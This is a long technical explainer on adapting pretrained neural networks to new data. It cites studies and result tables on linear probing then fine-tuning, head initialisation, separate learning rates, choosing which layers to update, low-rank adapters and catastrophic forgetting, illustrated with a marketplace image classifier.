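| Method | Learned weights | Squared error, in-distribution | Added squared error when x3 varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | (1.10, 0.88, 1.10) | 0.024 | 0.010 |
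| End-to-end, head starts at 0 | (1, 1, 0.66) | 0 | 0.118 |
| LP-FT | (1, 1, 1.10) | 0 | 0.010 |

End-to-end fine-tuning corrects the weight on x2 but damages the weight on x3. LP-FT, which trains the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, also corrects the weight on x2. It leaves the weight on x3 where head-only training put it, because the head was nearly right after that first stage and the encoder needed only a small change.

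LP-FT has much less theoretical support than this example suggests. Kumar and colleagues prove that it has no out-of-distribution error when the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone does equally well in that case. They could not derive an upper limit on its error for imperfect features, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

### Ten shifts in image data

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. For ImageNet they used a vision transformer from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. For the other datasets they used ResNet-50 networks pretrained with either CLIP or MoCo, a method that needs no labels. They chose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data.

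| Fine-tuned on → tested on | End-to-end | Head-only | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a different photo collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30: some kinds of each object → other kinds | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17: some kinds of each animal → other kinds | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
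| Satellite images: North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten shifted test sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average on the six in-distribution test sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The other four test sets are variants of ImageNet. End-to-end fine-tuning scored 71.5% on ImageNetV2, a close replica of the original, and head-only fine-tuning scored 69.7%. Head-only fine-tuning led on the other three, by 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and by 6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

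End-to-end fine-tuning beat head-only fine-tuning on the two shifted sets that researchers had built to resemble the training data, and lost on the other eight. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the 7-point average gap, and the median gap is about 4.5 points. In-distribution, head-only fine-tuning won only on DomainNet, which has about 20,000 training images.

None of these models trained on labels from the shifted data, so the out-of-distribution results apply to new listings that the marketplace has not yet labelled. For listings it has labelled and trained on, the closer guide is the last row of the table, where end-to-end fine-tuning leads head-only by 2 points.

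Overfitting could also explain the lower accuracy on shifted data. To test this, Kumar and colleagues made one exception to their protocol and chose each method's learning rate, stopping point or regularisation by its accuracy on the shifted data. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for end-to-end fine-tuning and 67.1% for head-only fine-tuning, so most of the gap remained, as the theorem predicts.

On Living-17, end-to-end fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. In-distribution features moved further than out-of-distribution features in nine of ten such comparisons. The exception was end-to-end fine-tuning on the satellite images.

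The result fits the theory in direction but not well in size. In the linear model, features in unseen directions stay fixed, whereas here the out-of-distribution features moved nearly 90% as far as the others. A deep network uses the same weights for all inputs, so an update for one image changes the features of most others. The large drop in movement under LP-FT supports the theory better, because it links the movement to the head's initial state.

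Two further tests covered cases where the theory should stop applying. On the CIFAR-10.1 replica, where the shift is tiny, end-to-end fine-tuning beat head-only training by almost 10 points. The second test replaced the encoder for Living-17 with an older MoCo checkpoint that scored 10% lower on ImageNet. Fine-tuning had less to damage in these weaker features, and it won on the shifted data too, by 71% to 66%.

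Head-only fine-tuning sometimes beat LP-FT on shifted data. With CLIP encoders on Living-17, it reached 87.6% with the vision transformer and 78.6% with the ResNet-50, compared with 86.1% and 77.0% for LP-FT. LP-FT still closed at least three-quarters of the gap between end-to-end and head-only fine-tuning, and it had the highest in-distribution accuracy with both encoders.

### How long to train the head first

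The theorem treats the starting head as either bad or perfect. A developer can also stop linear probing part-way, which leaves some error for the encoder to respond to. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, studied this choice by splitting each change in a feature vector into factors. For a linear head W and learning rate γ, one gradient step changes the features of example j by approximately

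(γ/N) · Σ_n K(j, n) · Wᵀ · (e_n − p_n)

where N is the number of training examples and e_n is a vector with 1 at the correct label of example n and 0 elsewhere. The first factor, K(j, n), measures how much an update that changes the features of example n also changes those of example j, and it varies slowly during fine-tuning. The head sets the direction of the change. The error e_n − p_n sets its size, and Ren and colleagues call it the "energy" of the update. The word has nothing to do with the electricity that training consumes.

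From this they derive a limit on how far features move over the whole of fine-tuning:

average ‖h_T(x) − h_0(x)‖ ≤ c · average ‖e − p_0‖

The left side of the bound is the distance between an example's features before and after fine-tuning, and the right side contains the head's prediction error when the encoder starts to train. The constant c grows with the learning rate and the length of training. The proof assumes a linear head of bounded size, a fixed K, and errors that shrink throughout training. Ren and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so it is better for comparing starting heads than for predicting distances.

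For the three new shoe labels, a head with all-zero rows gives each label a probability of 1/3, so its error ‖e − p‖ is 0.82. If the head puts 90% on the correct label and 5% on each of the others after some linear probing, the error is 0.12, and the limit on feature movement is about seven times lower for the same c.

If linear probing continues until the head fits every training example, the error approaches zero and so does the encoder's gradient. The features then stay close to where pretraining left them, and LP-FT becomes nearly the same as head-only fine-tuning, with the same limit on performance. This happens most easily when there are fewer labelled examples than features.

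Ren and colleagues compared different lengths of linear probing, up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), before fine-tuning everything. They picked the best length by validation accuracy and report results on test data. Four of their ten settings show the range:

| Pretraining → new task | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels → flower species | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
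| ImageNet with labels → STL10 photographs | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with labels → flower species | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| Molecular properties → Tox21 toxicity data | 81.3% | 79.7% | 83.3% |

The best probing length beat both no probing and 200 epochs of probing in all ten settings, by 0.1 to 3 points. Probing for 200 epochs beat no probing in only four. These are in-distribution results, so they do not conflict with the gains Kumar and colleagues found on shifted data, but they suggest that training the head to convergence is a poor default when the new task differs from the old one.

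In the third row, the pretrained features suited the new task so badly that the head reached only 7% accuracy on its training data. The bound allows the features to change a lot when training starts from such a head, yet the result was 17 points worse than starting from a random head. The size of the error cannot explain this. A head fitted to unsuitable features presumably pushes the updates in an unhelpful direction, which the bound does not account for.

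Ren and colleagues found that a random head's weights also change quickly in the first steps, so the encoder receives updates in inconsistent directions. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they fine-tuned seven copies of one network after different amounts of probing, then paired every resulting encoder with every resulting head. Encoders that had started with little or no probing worked badly with the heads of other copies, while those that had started with longer probing were largely interchangeable. This matters wherever other services use the encoder's vectors.

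Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses a linear regression model whose final features can be solved for, and sorts the outcomes into tiny, mild and strong adaptation. If the starting head's predictions are between half and all of the size of the correct outputs, the features mainly grow longer and keep their direction. With weaker starting predictions the features begin to rotate, and with predictions near zero they rotate sharply and shrink. Mild stretching pushes overlapping classes apart without rearranging them, which fits the finding that a partly trained head is often the best starting point. When a ResNet-18 was moved from ImageNet to STL10, stopping the head's initial training at roughly 85% accuracy often worked better than training it to convergence.

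Another way to leave some error for the encoder is to train the head on smoothed labels, which put 90% of the weight on the correct label and spread 10% evenly over all of them, and then fine-tune on ordinary labels. Even a fully converged head then starts fine-tuning with a small error. For an encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels and moved to STL10, smoothing increased the squared distance that the features moved, from 6.7 to 9.3, and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. Smoothing the labels in both stages removed the benefit. If a linear head instead cannot get its error low enough, a two-layer head can. Ren offers no way to calculate in advance how much adaptation a task needs, and recommends trying several probing lengths and comparing validation accuracy.

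### Different learning rates for head and encoder

Instead of training the head first, a developer can train both parts at once with a much smaller learning rate for the encoder. The head's errors then shrink before the encoder has changed much. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times higher for the head and got 80.4% out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with about 78% for ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning and 82.6% for LP-FT. L2-SP, which penalises the encoder's weights for moving away from their pretrained values, gave 80.0%.

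*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) gives a stronger theoretical reason to use separate learning rates when the new task needs a feature that the encoder lacks. The encoder is made of units that each output max(0, w·x), where w is the unit's weight vector. The correct output for the new task is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has found m of them exactly, and one spare unit, which starts with tiny weights in a random direction, has to become the missing one.

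In the extreme case where the head learns infinitely faster than the encoder, the head is always the best possible one for the current features. The spare unit then moves far faster than the m pretrained units. If its weight vector has length α, the head must multiply its output by a factor proportional to 1/α for the unit to have any effect. This increases the gradient on the unit by the same factor, and because the unit is also short, its direction turns at a rate proportional to 1/α². As α approaches zero, only the spare unit moves during the first phase of training.

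Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, the spare unit converges to the missing feature using a number of labelled examples proportional to the input dimension d, however many features pretraining learned. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. So pretraining reduces the data needed even for a feature it did not supply.

The proof applies only when the inputs are Gaussian, the true features are orthogonal, only one feature is missing, and d exceeds a constant times m². The loss has false minima, but the last condition makes it likely that the spare unit starts in a region from which it reaches the right answer. Convergence is slow at first, with a delay proportional to m.

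In this setting LP-FT delays the distortion but does not prevent it. Linear probing finds the best head for an encoder that lacks a feature, so the weights on the pretrained features partly compensate for the missing one. That head is wrong for the complete encoder. With 20 orthogonal features, Boursier and Flammarion's formulas give each pretrained feature a weight of about 1.04 after probing, instead of the correct 1. As the network learns the missing feature, the head has to bring these weights back down. In the second stage of LP-FT the encoder trains at the same rate as the head, so the pretrained features shift during the correction. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that the pretrained features are already perfect for the new task.

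Their toy experiment used m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 training examples. The true features were drawn at random, so they were not exactly at right angles. The learning rate was 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for the encoder, which is 1,000 times smaller. They measured distortion by applying the refit test to the pretraining task.

Every method except linear probing reached almost zero training loss, so their test losses differed because they reached different solutions. LP-FT had its lowest test loss at epoch 160, before it had learned the missing feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned that feature, but its test loss was worse because the other 20 features had drifted. Its final distortion was comparable to that of ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning. Even a small drift, with a cosine similarity of about 99.7% between old and new features, was enough to hurt predictions. Two-timescale training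 and L2-SP both learned the missing feature with almost no distortion, but needed many more epochs to reach their best results.

This damage differs from that in the two-input example. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the 4,000 examples cover all 500 input directions. But the encoder has 10,500 weights, far more than 4,000 examples can determine, so training the whole network at the full learning rate overfits and loses what the encoder had correctly learned in pretraining. When the labelled set is small, distorting the encoder can therefore hurt test performance even if the input distribution doesn't shift.

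The toy result also appears to contradict the Living-17 comparison, where LP-FT beat the higher head learning rate. But the ratio there was 10, not 1,000, and the pretrained features already suited the task well, so there may have been little to gain from training the encoder. Boursier and Flammarion tested only synthetic data, and no result on real images or text yet shows whether a ratio near 1,000 is practical.

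They also replaced the idealised starting point with a network they had pretrained. It had 100 units, and the new task used only 10 of the 20 old features plus a new one. All methods needed more data and more epochs than before. LP-FT distorted the features less than ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning. Two-timescale training again recovered the new feature with little distortion, and apparently did slightly better than L2-SP.

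## Choosing which layers to update for a given shift

Head-only fine-tuning cannot supply information that the encoder lacks, and end-to-end fine-tuning can damage features that were already useful. A developer can also update only the layers that no longer suit the new data. For the marketplace's photos of sneakers on duvets, those may be the first layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures. The later layers and the head may still work, because a sneaker's shape has not changed.

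Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. Surgical fine-tuning means training one contiguous group of layers and freezing the rest, including the head unless it is the chosen group. They sort shifts into three types and expect a different group to work best for each.

When image quality changes, for example through blur or noise, the early layers can learn to undo the change, so the later layers receive roughly the same input as before. When the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups, such as different vegetables under the label "vegetables", the middle layers have to change, because they combine simple patterns into object parts. The edge and texture features still apply, and so does the final step from "looks like a vegetable" to the label. When the same features should lead to different labels, only the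 head has to change.

### Results on seven datasets

For each dataset, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on a large source set, fine-tuned it on a small labelled sample of shifted data (1,000 images for corrupted CIFAR-10, 850 for Living-17), and tested it on other shifted images. The models in the feature-distortion experiments were not fine-tuned on any labelled shifted data.

| Type of change | Dataset | Whole network | Best single block | Auto-RGN |
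|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | CIFAR-10-C, corrupted images | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C, corrupted images | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Subgroups | Living-17 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Subgroups | Entity-30 | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Labels | CIFAR-Flip, class numbers reversed | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Labels | Waterbirds | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Labels | CelebA | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

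The last column shows an automatic method, explained below. In the Waterbirds source set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so the network learns to rely on the background. The new data break this link between bird type and background. CelebA has a similar link between gender and hair colour.

Updating the first block worked best when image quality changed, a middle block when subgroups changed, and the head when labels changed. The lead over updating the whole network ranged from 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the noise, to 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip, an artificial case in which the old features need no change. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the lead shrank as the labelled set grew, and Lee and colleagues expect updating more layers to help when labels are plentiful.

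A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP showed a similar pattern on two naturally occurring shifts. On tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, training only the first (embedding) layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 90.1% for the head. On satellite images from different regions and years, training the last three layers gave 44.9%, the whole network 38.9% and the head 36.9%, only slightly above the 35.5% of a model with no update. The types of these shifts are harder to identify in advance.

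In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block of a trained network, then compared tuning each block alone with tuning the whole network. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning the whole network and 33.7% for tuning the head. When the noise was in any other block, tuning the noisy block beat tuning the whole network by less than a percentage point. When the noise was in the head, tuning the last encoder block worked about as well as tuning the head (92.0% and 91.8%), but when the noise was in the last encoder block, tuning the head reached only 62.0%.

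### Why a correct head can still be worth freezing

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network that predicts v · φ(Bx), where φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose every new input is an old input multiplied by an invertible matrix A, as with a brightness change, and the correct outputs stay the same. Replacing B with B·A⁻¹ gives B·A⁻¹·A·x = Bx, which restores the old features, so the old head still works. Retraining only the head can fail. If A reverses the sign of every input and all the old features were positive, φ turns every new feature into zero, and the network predicts zero whatever the head v is.

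If the inputs stay the same and every output is multiplied by t, multiplying the head by t solves the problem. Retraining only the first layer can fail when t = −1, because a head with positive weights on features that are never negative cannot produce a negative output.

These results concern what each layer could fix with unlimited data. Another theorem covers small labelled sets, using a linear version of the network without φ. Suppose the true output is x1 + x2 + x3, and only x1 and x2 varied in the pretraining data. Pretraining produced one feature with weights (1, 1, 0) and a head v = 1. In the new data x3 also varies, but x2 happens not to vary in the small labelled sample.

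With the head frozen, training raises the third weight from 0 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the right answer. If the head trains too, v² minus the summed squares of the feature weights keeps its starting value of −1, by the same rule as in the two-input example. The weight on x2 stays at 1 because x2 never varies. Training therefore ends at v = 1.19, with weights of 0.84 on x1 and x3. The network fits the sample perfectly, but it now multiplies x2 by 1.19 instead of 1. Training the head first would not have prevented this, because the head was already correct at the start.

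The theorem assumes that half the new inputs come from the old distribution and half from directions orthogonal to it. With high probability, first-layer tuning reaches zero error and end-to-end fine-tuning never does. For one new direction and a 95% guarantee, the proof needs at least 37 examples, and the old data must span more dimensions than there are examples. The theorem uses a network with a single feature to show that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

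### Picking layers from gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested methods that need one run in total. Auto-RGN computes, for each set of weights, the relative gradient norm

‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where g is the gradient on the new data and θ the current weights. A high ratio means that the new data push hard on those weights for their size. At each epoch the method rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate by them. It matched or beat the whole-network update on all seven datasets, but trailed the best block by up to 6.1 points. Auto-SNR, which freezes layers whose gradients look noisy, did worse on most shifts and reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

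Selection rules are not always compared with the best block, which is a demanding test. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used gradient norms on misclassified images to choose three of a network's seven layer groups for retraining. Retraining them fixed a net 7 of 453 errors, but when the same procedure was run on all 35 possible triples, the chosen one ranked 11th, no better than a random pick. Triples containing the top-ranked layer did fix a net 6.2 errors on average, while the rest added a net 1.4. The data had not shifted in this experiment, and accuracy differed by only about 0.4 points between the best and worst triples, so the results are little evidence about large shifts.

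### Adding the cost of each block

*Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Huang, Millar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same three-way rule to a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The table gives the accuracy of each choice, averaged over three sizes of labelled set, and the energy it saved compared with updating the whole network.

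| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Head | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 75.2% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| New subgroups | 48.6% | 57.6% | 68.3% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| Reversed labels | 21.3% | 38.7% | 64.3% | 84.7% | 61.1% |
| Energy saved | 15.9% | 33.7% | 47.2% | 69.6% | – |

Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 15.30 points and an average energy saving of 41.57%, but the two figures have different baselines. The accuracy gain is measured against the mean of the four single-block updates, three of which are the wrong choice for any given shift. Compared with updating the whole network, updating the matching block gained 0.1, 1.0 and 23.6 points. The energy saving is relative to updating the whole network, but it is averaged over all four blocks, not just the matching one.

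For corrupted images, the rule saves 16% of the energy at equal accuracy. The saving is small because the error signal must pass back through every later layer to reach the first block, even when those layers are frozen. Huang and colleagues measured the energy used above idle on the Raspberry Pi, but took most accuracy figures from a GPU with larger batches. In a check on one dataset, training on one image at a time, as the device does, lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

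*ADEPT* (Dhingra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores each block by its relative gradient norm divided by the product of the energy and time needed to train it. For every small batch of examples, it draws a random number k and updates the k highest-scoring blocks. With six blocks, the highest-scoring block is updated for every batch and the lowest-scoring block for about a sixth of them.

The ranking of layers depends on the hardware. For corrupted images, the head ranked first on a chip that stores weights inside its memory, because training the head there takes almost no resources. On a processor that fetches weights from external memory, the input layer ranked first and the head fifth. In Dhingra and colleagues' simulations of the memory-based designs, the method reduced the product of energy and time by a factor of up to 8.1 relative to updating every layer. Its accuracy on corrupted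 images was 75.5%, compared with 75.3% for Auto-RGN.

They also fine-tuned one network on frosted images, then snowy ones, then foggy ones. Ranking the layers once, after the frost stage, gave 83.9% accuracy on snow and 80.2% on fog. Re-ranking them every epoch, using gradients that training already computes, gave 86.8% and 83.9%, close to Auto-RGN's 87.0% and 83.8%. Frost, snow and fog are all changes in image quality, so a rule based only on the type of shift would have chosen the same layers for all three.

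### When the smallest update is too small

Normalisation layers rescale a network's features and hold very few weights, so tuning them along with the head is a popular minimal update. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* tested this update on a network that predicts airflow around wings. The network was first trained on 254,909 simulations of conventional wing sections, then adapted using 1,000 simulations of a new family of shapes. In a second task, the simulations also modelled where smooth flow turns turbulent. The 1,000 examples covered either many shapes with about one flow condition each (broad) or far fewer shapes with many conditions (deep). The table shows the average error in predicted lift.

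| Task and sampling | Everything, from scratch | Normalisation and head (0.05% of weights) | Added adapter (5% extra weights) | Decoder only (35%) | Whole pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes, broad | 0.0453 | 0.0478 | 0.0353 | 0.0358 | 0.0329 |
| New shapes, deep | 0.0537 | 0.0566 | 0.0412 | 0.0399 | 0.0387 |
| New shapes and physics, broad | 0.0528 | 0.0602 | 0.0464 | 0.0479 | 0.0421 |
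| New shapes and physics, deep | 0.0605 | 0.0602 | 0.0487 | 0.0493 | 0.0478 |

The decoder, the second half of this network, expands a compressed description of the flow back to a full grid. The adapter is a set of small trainable modules that run beside the frozen layers.

Tuning only the normalisation layers and head did worse than training from scratch in three rows and about the same in the fourth, so the new shapes required more than rescaling old features. In the second row, the adapter achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's gain over training from scratch. The same adapter had an error of 0.1117 on a frozen network without pretraining, so its success depended on the pretrained features.

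The gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning does not vary consistently with the type of shift. Adding the new physics widened the gap from 0.0024 to 0.0043 with broad sampling but narrowed it from 0.0025 to 0.0009 with deep sampling, and the study reports no trend. Each figure comes from a single draw of training data, and other draws changed comparable errors by up to 6%, which is about the size of most of these gaps.

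*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that tuning normalisation layers works when the training sample represents the target data well, whatever the size of the shift. The airflow results support this only in part, because broad sampling lowered the error of the normalisation-and-head update on the first task but made no difference on the second.

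### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most widely used method of adapting a large network without training all its weights. It keeps a layer's weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + A·B

If the frozen matrix W₀ is d × d, the trainable matrices A and B are d × r and r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the layer has 16.8 million frozen weights and 131,072 trainable ones, or 0.8% as many.

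With LoRA, a layer outputs W₀z + A(Bz) for an input z. A frozen layer lacks the second term, so its output for a given z is fixed. LoRA can change that output, but only by adding a combination of the r columns of A, weighted by the r numbers in Bz. When many layers have adapters, the nonlinear steps between them can spread these changes across more than r directions in the final feature vector.

In the earlier three-variable example, the encoder kept x1 and x2 while the task needed x1 and x3, so any new head had an error of at least 0.64. A rank-one adapter with B = (0, −1, 1) and A = (0, 1) removes this lower bound by adding x3 − x2 to the second feature, which changes it from x2 to x3. Old heads that relied on x2 fail while the adapter is active, but removing the adapter restores the original encoder exactly.

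LoRA usually does not update a language model's output layer. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed a model's weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning did, and it left the input embedding and output layers unchanged. A developer with new labels therefore has to train a new head alongside the adapters.

The evidence on whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in accuracy is mixed. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that LoRA falls well short on code and mathematics, where full updates have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapters. On the narrower task of detecting unsafe prompts, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning over 15 runs each. The scores were this close only after both learning rates were tuned, which raised LoRA by 1.88 points and lowered full fine-tuning by 0.56. A poorly chosen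 learning rate could explain some of LoRA's reported shortfalls, though probably not the large ones.

LoRA also suits some layers better than others. Dhingra and colleagues point out that image filters are often 3 by 3, so a rank-one version saves only a third of the weights. They instead apply the low-rank matrices across a layer's channels. On one chip, this cut the resources needed to train the last block to about a quarter, but it did almost nothing for the first blocks, where most of the resources go to storing large intermediate results. Those first blocks most need training when images are corrupted.

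### Estimating the shift first

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule requires knowing the type of drift in advance, and that in practice it is often unknown. For the marketplace, this is a bigger problem with photographs than with labels. The category team knows when it has moved smartwatches or split "shoes", but nobody tells it when sellers start photographing goods on beds. A change like the smartwatch move cannot be detected from unlabelled listings, because the titles and pictures stay the same.

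Changes in the images can be detected in unlabelled data, but the signal can be weak. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compared ImageNet photographs with shifted sets at each layer of a vision transformer. At most layers, images of unfamiliar kinds of objects were easier to tell apart from the ImageNet photographs than altered images of familiar objects were. Feature distance alone can also be misleading. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) adapted a classifier of computer-science papers to later data, and macro-F1 was 23.0% with feature distance as the only signal and 49.8% with several signals combined.

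Choosing the wrong layers does the most harm when a model adapts without labels. Lee and colleagues updated a network to make more confident predictions on a stream of unlabelled, corrupted ImageNet images. Updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating every layer lowered it to 1.8%. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) proposes choosing a layer for each incoming sample based on how consistently that layer's gradients point in one direction, and reports better results than updating all layers.

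The most direct test of estimating the shift used robot policies. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) divided five policies into regions such as the vision encoder, the language model and the action head. For each shift, they fine-tuned each region alone and measured how far its weights moved. Changes in lighting and colour mainly affected the vision encoder, and reworded instructions mainly affected the language model. New objects affected both the vision encoder and the action head, which no single contiguous block covers.

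They then tried to predict this ranking from ten unlabelled observations by comparing the features with stored summaries of the original data and measuring gradients of a loss that needs no labels. The median rank correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.91, although each model has only three to six regions to rank. The method gives each region a LoRA adapter whose rank is proportional to the region's score.

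When Syed and colleagues applied four kinds of shift at once in simulation, one policy succeeded in 23.4% of trials with no update and 74.6% after full fine-tuning. With the number of trainable weights fixed at 16 million, the policy succeeded in 56.1% of trials when all of them went to the most affected region, 62.4% when they were split evenly across regions, and 73.4% when they were divided by score. Updating only the most affected region also did worse than the even split for the other four policies. Real data usually change in several ways at once, as when new sellers arrive in the same month that the team splits the "shoes" label, so tests of one shift at a time probably overstate how well updating a single block works.

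The type of shift also did not reliably predict which part of the network was affected. In simulation, clutter around the target mainly affected the action head. On a physical robot, a shift of nominally the same type hid part of the target, and the signal spread across the middle and late vision layers. Dividing the adapter budget by score there gave 16 successes in 30 attempts, compared with 19 for full fine-tuning. Syed and colleagues found no significant difference between the ways of allocating the adapters.

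## Forgetting and outdated heads when the encoder is updated repeatedly

The experiments on choosing layers mostly evaluated models on their new data. A marketplace that updates its classifier every few months also needs it to keep working on the old categories, and each update starts from the previous update's encoder. Training only on the newest listings can make accuracy on older labels collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The encoder may have lost the information needed to predict the old labels, or it may still represent that information but in a form that no longer matches the old head.

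### The same error from two causes

In the three-variable example, the encoder kept x1 and x2, and a new task needed x3. Suppose the old task was to predict x2. The old head has weights (0, 1) on the features (x1, x2) and zero error. An end-to-end update on the new task then changes the encoder without using any old data.

If the encoder now outputs (x1, x3), the old head returns x3 as its prediction of x2. Since x2 and x3 are independent with variance 1, the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Neither output carries information about x2, so the best refitted head always predicts zero, which gives an error of 1.

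If the encoder instead outputs (x2, x1), the old head returns x1, and its error is again 2. A refitted head with weights (1, 0) has an error of 0.

The old head's accuracy is the same in both cases, so only the refit test distinguishes them. Refitting halves the error even in the first case, because the old head was adding an unrelated variable to its prediction.

### How much of the loss a new head recovers

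Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) ran an early version of this test in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained three kinds of network on one task and then the other. Each task had its own head, so the first head did not change during the second task. Afterwards they trained a linear classifier for the first task on each network's internal activations.

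| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Afterwards, with the original head | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Afterwards, with a new linear classifier | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| New linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The new classifier recovered 83% of the lost accuracy for DenseNet, 93% for ResNet and 96% for VGG. The last row of the table shows that not just any large set of activations would have been enough. But the classifier could use activations from every stage of the network, and after the second task it relied less on the final stages than before. So the table shows that the information survived somewhere in the network, but not necessarily in the final feature vector.

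Other tests by Ramasesh and colleagues traced the forgetting to the later layers. Restoring the last blocks to their earlier weights recovered much of the first task's accuracy, and freezing the first few blocks during the second task lowered accuracy on that task only slightly. They also found that first training the new head alone for up to five epochs, as in LP-FT, reduced forgetting of the first task without hurting performance on the second.

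*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* extended the refit test to several standard benchmarks. The features often degraded little even when training did nothing to prevent forgetting. In long sequences of tasks, such training sometimes preserved features about as well as methods designed to protect them.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that this measure understates the loss. A new linear head can do fairly well on a task before the encoder has trained on it, because features learned for other tasks help. The features then have less to gain from the task, and so less to lose. Hess and colleagues divide the loss by the gain:

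relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a new head on a five-class task scores 60% before the encoder trains on the task, 70% just afterwards and 61% several tasks later. The absolute loss is 9 points, and the relative loss is 90% of the 10 points gained. If the network's own head goes from 20% (chance) to 70% and then to 25%, its absolute loss is 45 points, but its relative loss is also 90%.

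Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each, taken from MiniImageNet. Apart from the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, just as the outputs did. To explain the exception, the researchers trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, its features were about as good for the missing task as the first network's, so the first network had kept only what later tasks could also have taught it.

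The absolute figure matters more to a marketplace that only wants its old categories to work, since it measures how much accuracy a refit can restore. The relative figure matters to a team that expects its encoder to improve with every update. Hess and colleagues compared the final network with a combination of copies saved after each task. The combination had clearly better features for a task that neither had seen, so forgetting had slowed the encoder's general improvement.

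These networks began with random weights. Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and found that their features lost almost no linear separability over ten tasks, even with very little replay, which means mixing stored old examples into the new training data. Across their experiments, a small store was enough to protect the features, but the gap between the network's own accuracy and that of a refitted head closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own head.

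Their theory suggests why the features fade without replay. Late in training, gradients move features only within the directions that separate the current classes. Soon after a new task starts, the old classes' average features lose their component in those directions. Gradients don't affect the remaining component, but weight decay shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With their CIFAR-100 settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it would fall to 37% of its size after 100,000 steps. The theory also predicts that any amount of replay keeps old classes separable in the long run. It describes networks trained to convergence, so it does not cover the first steps of an update, when much of the forgetting probably happens.

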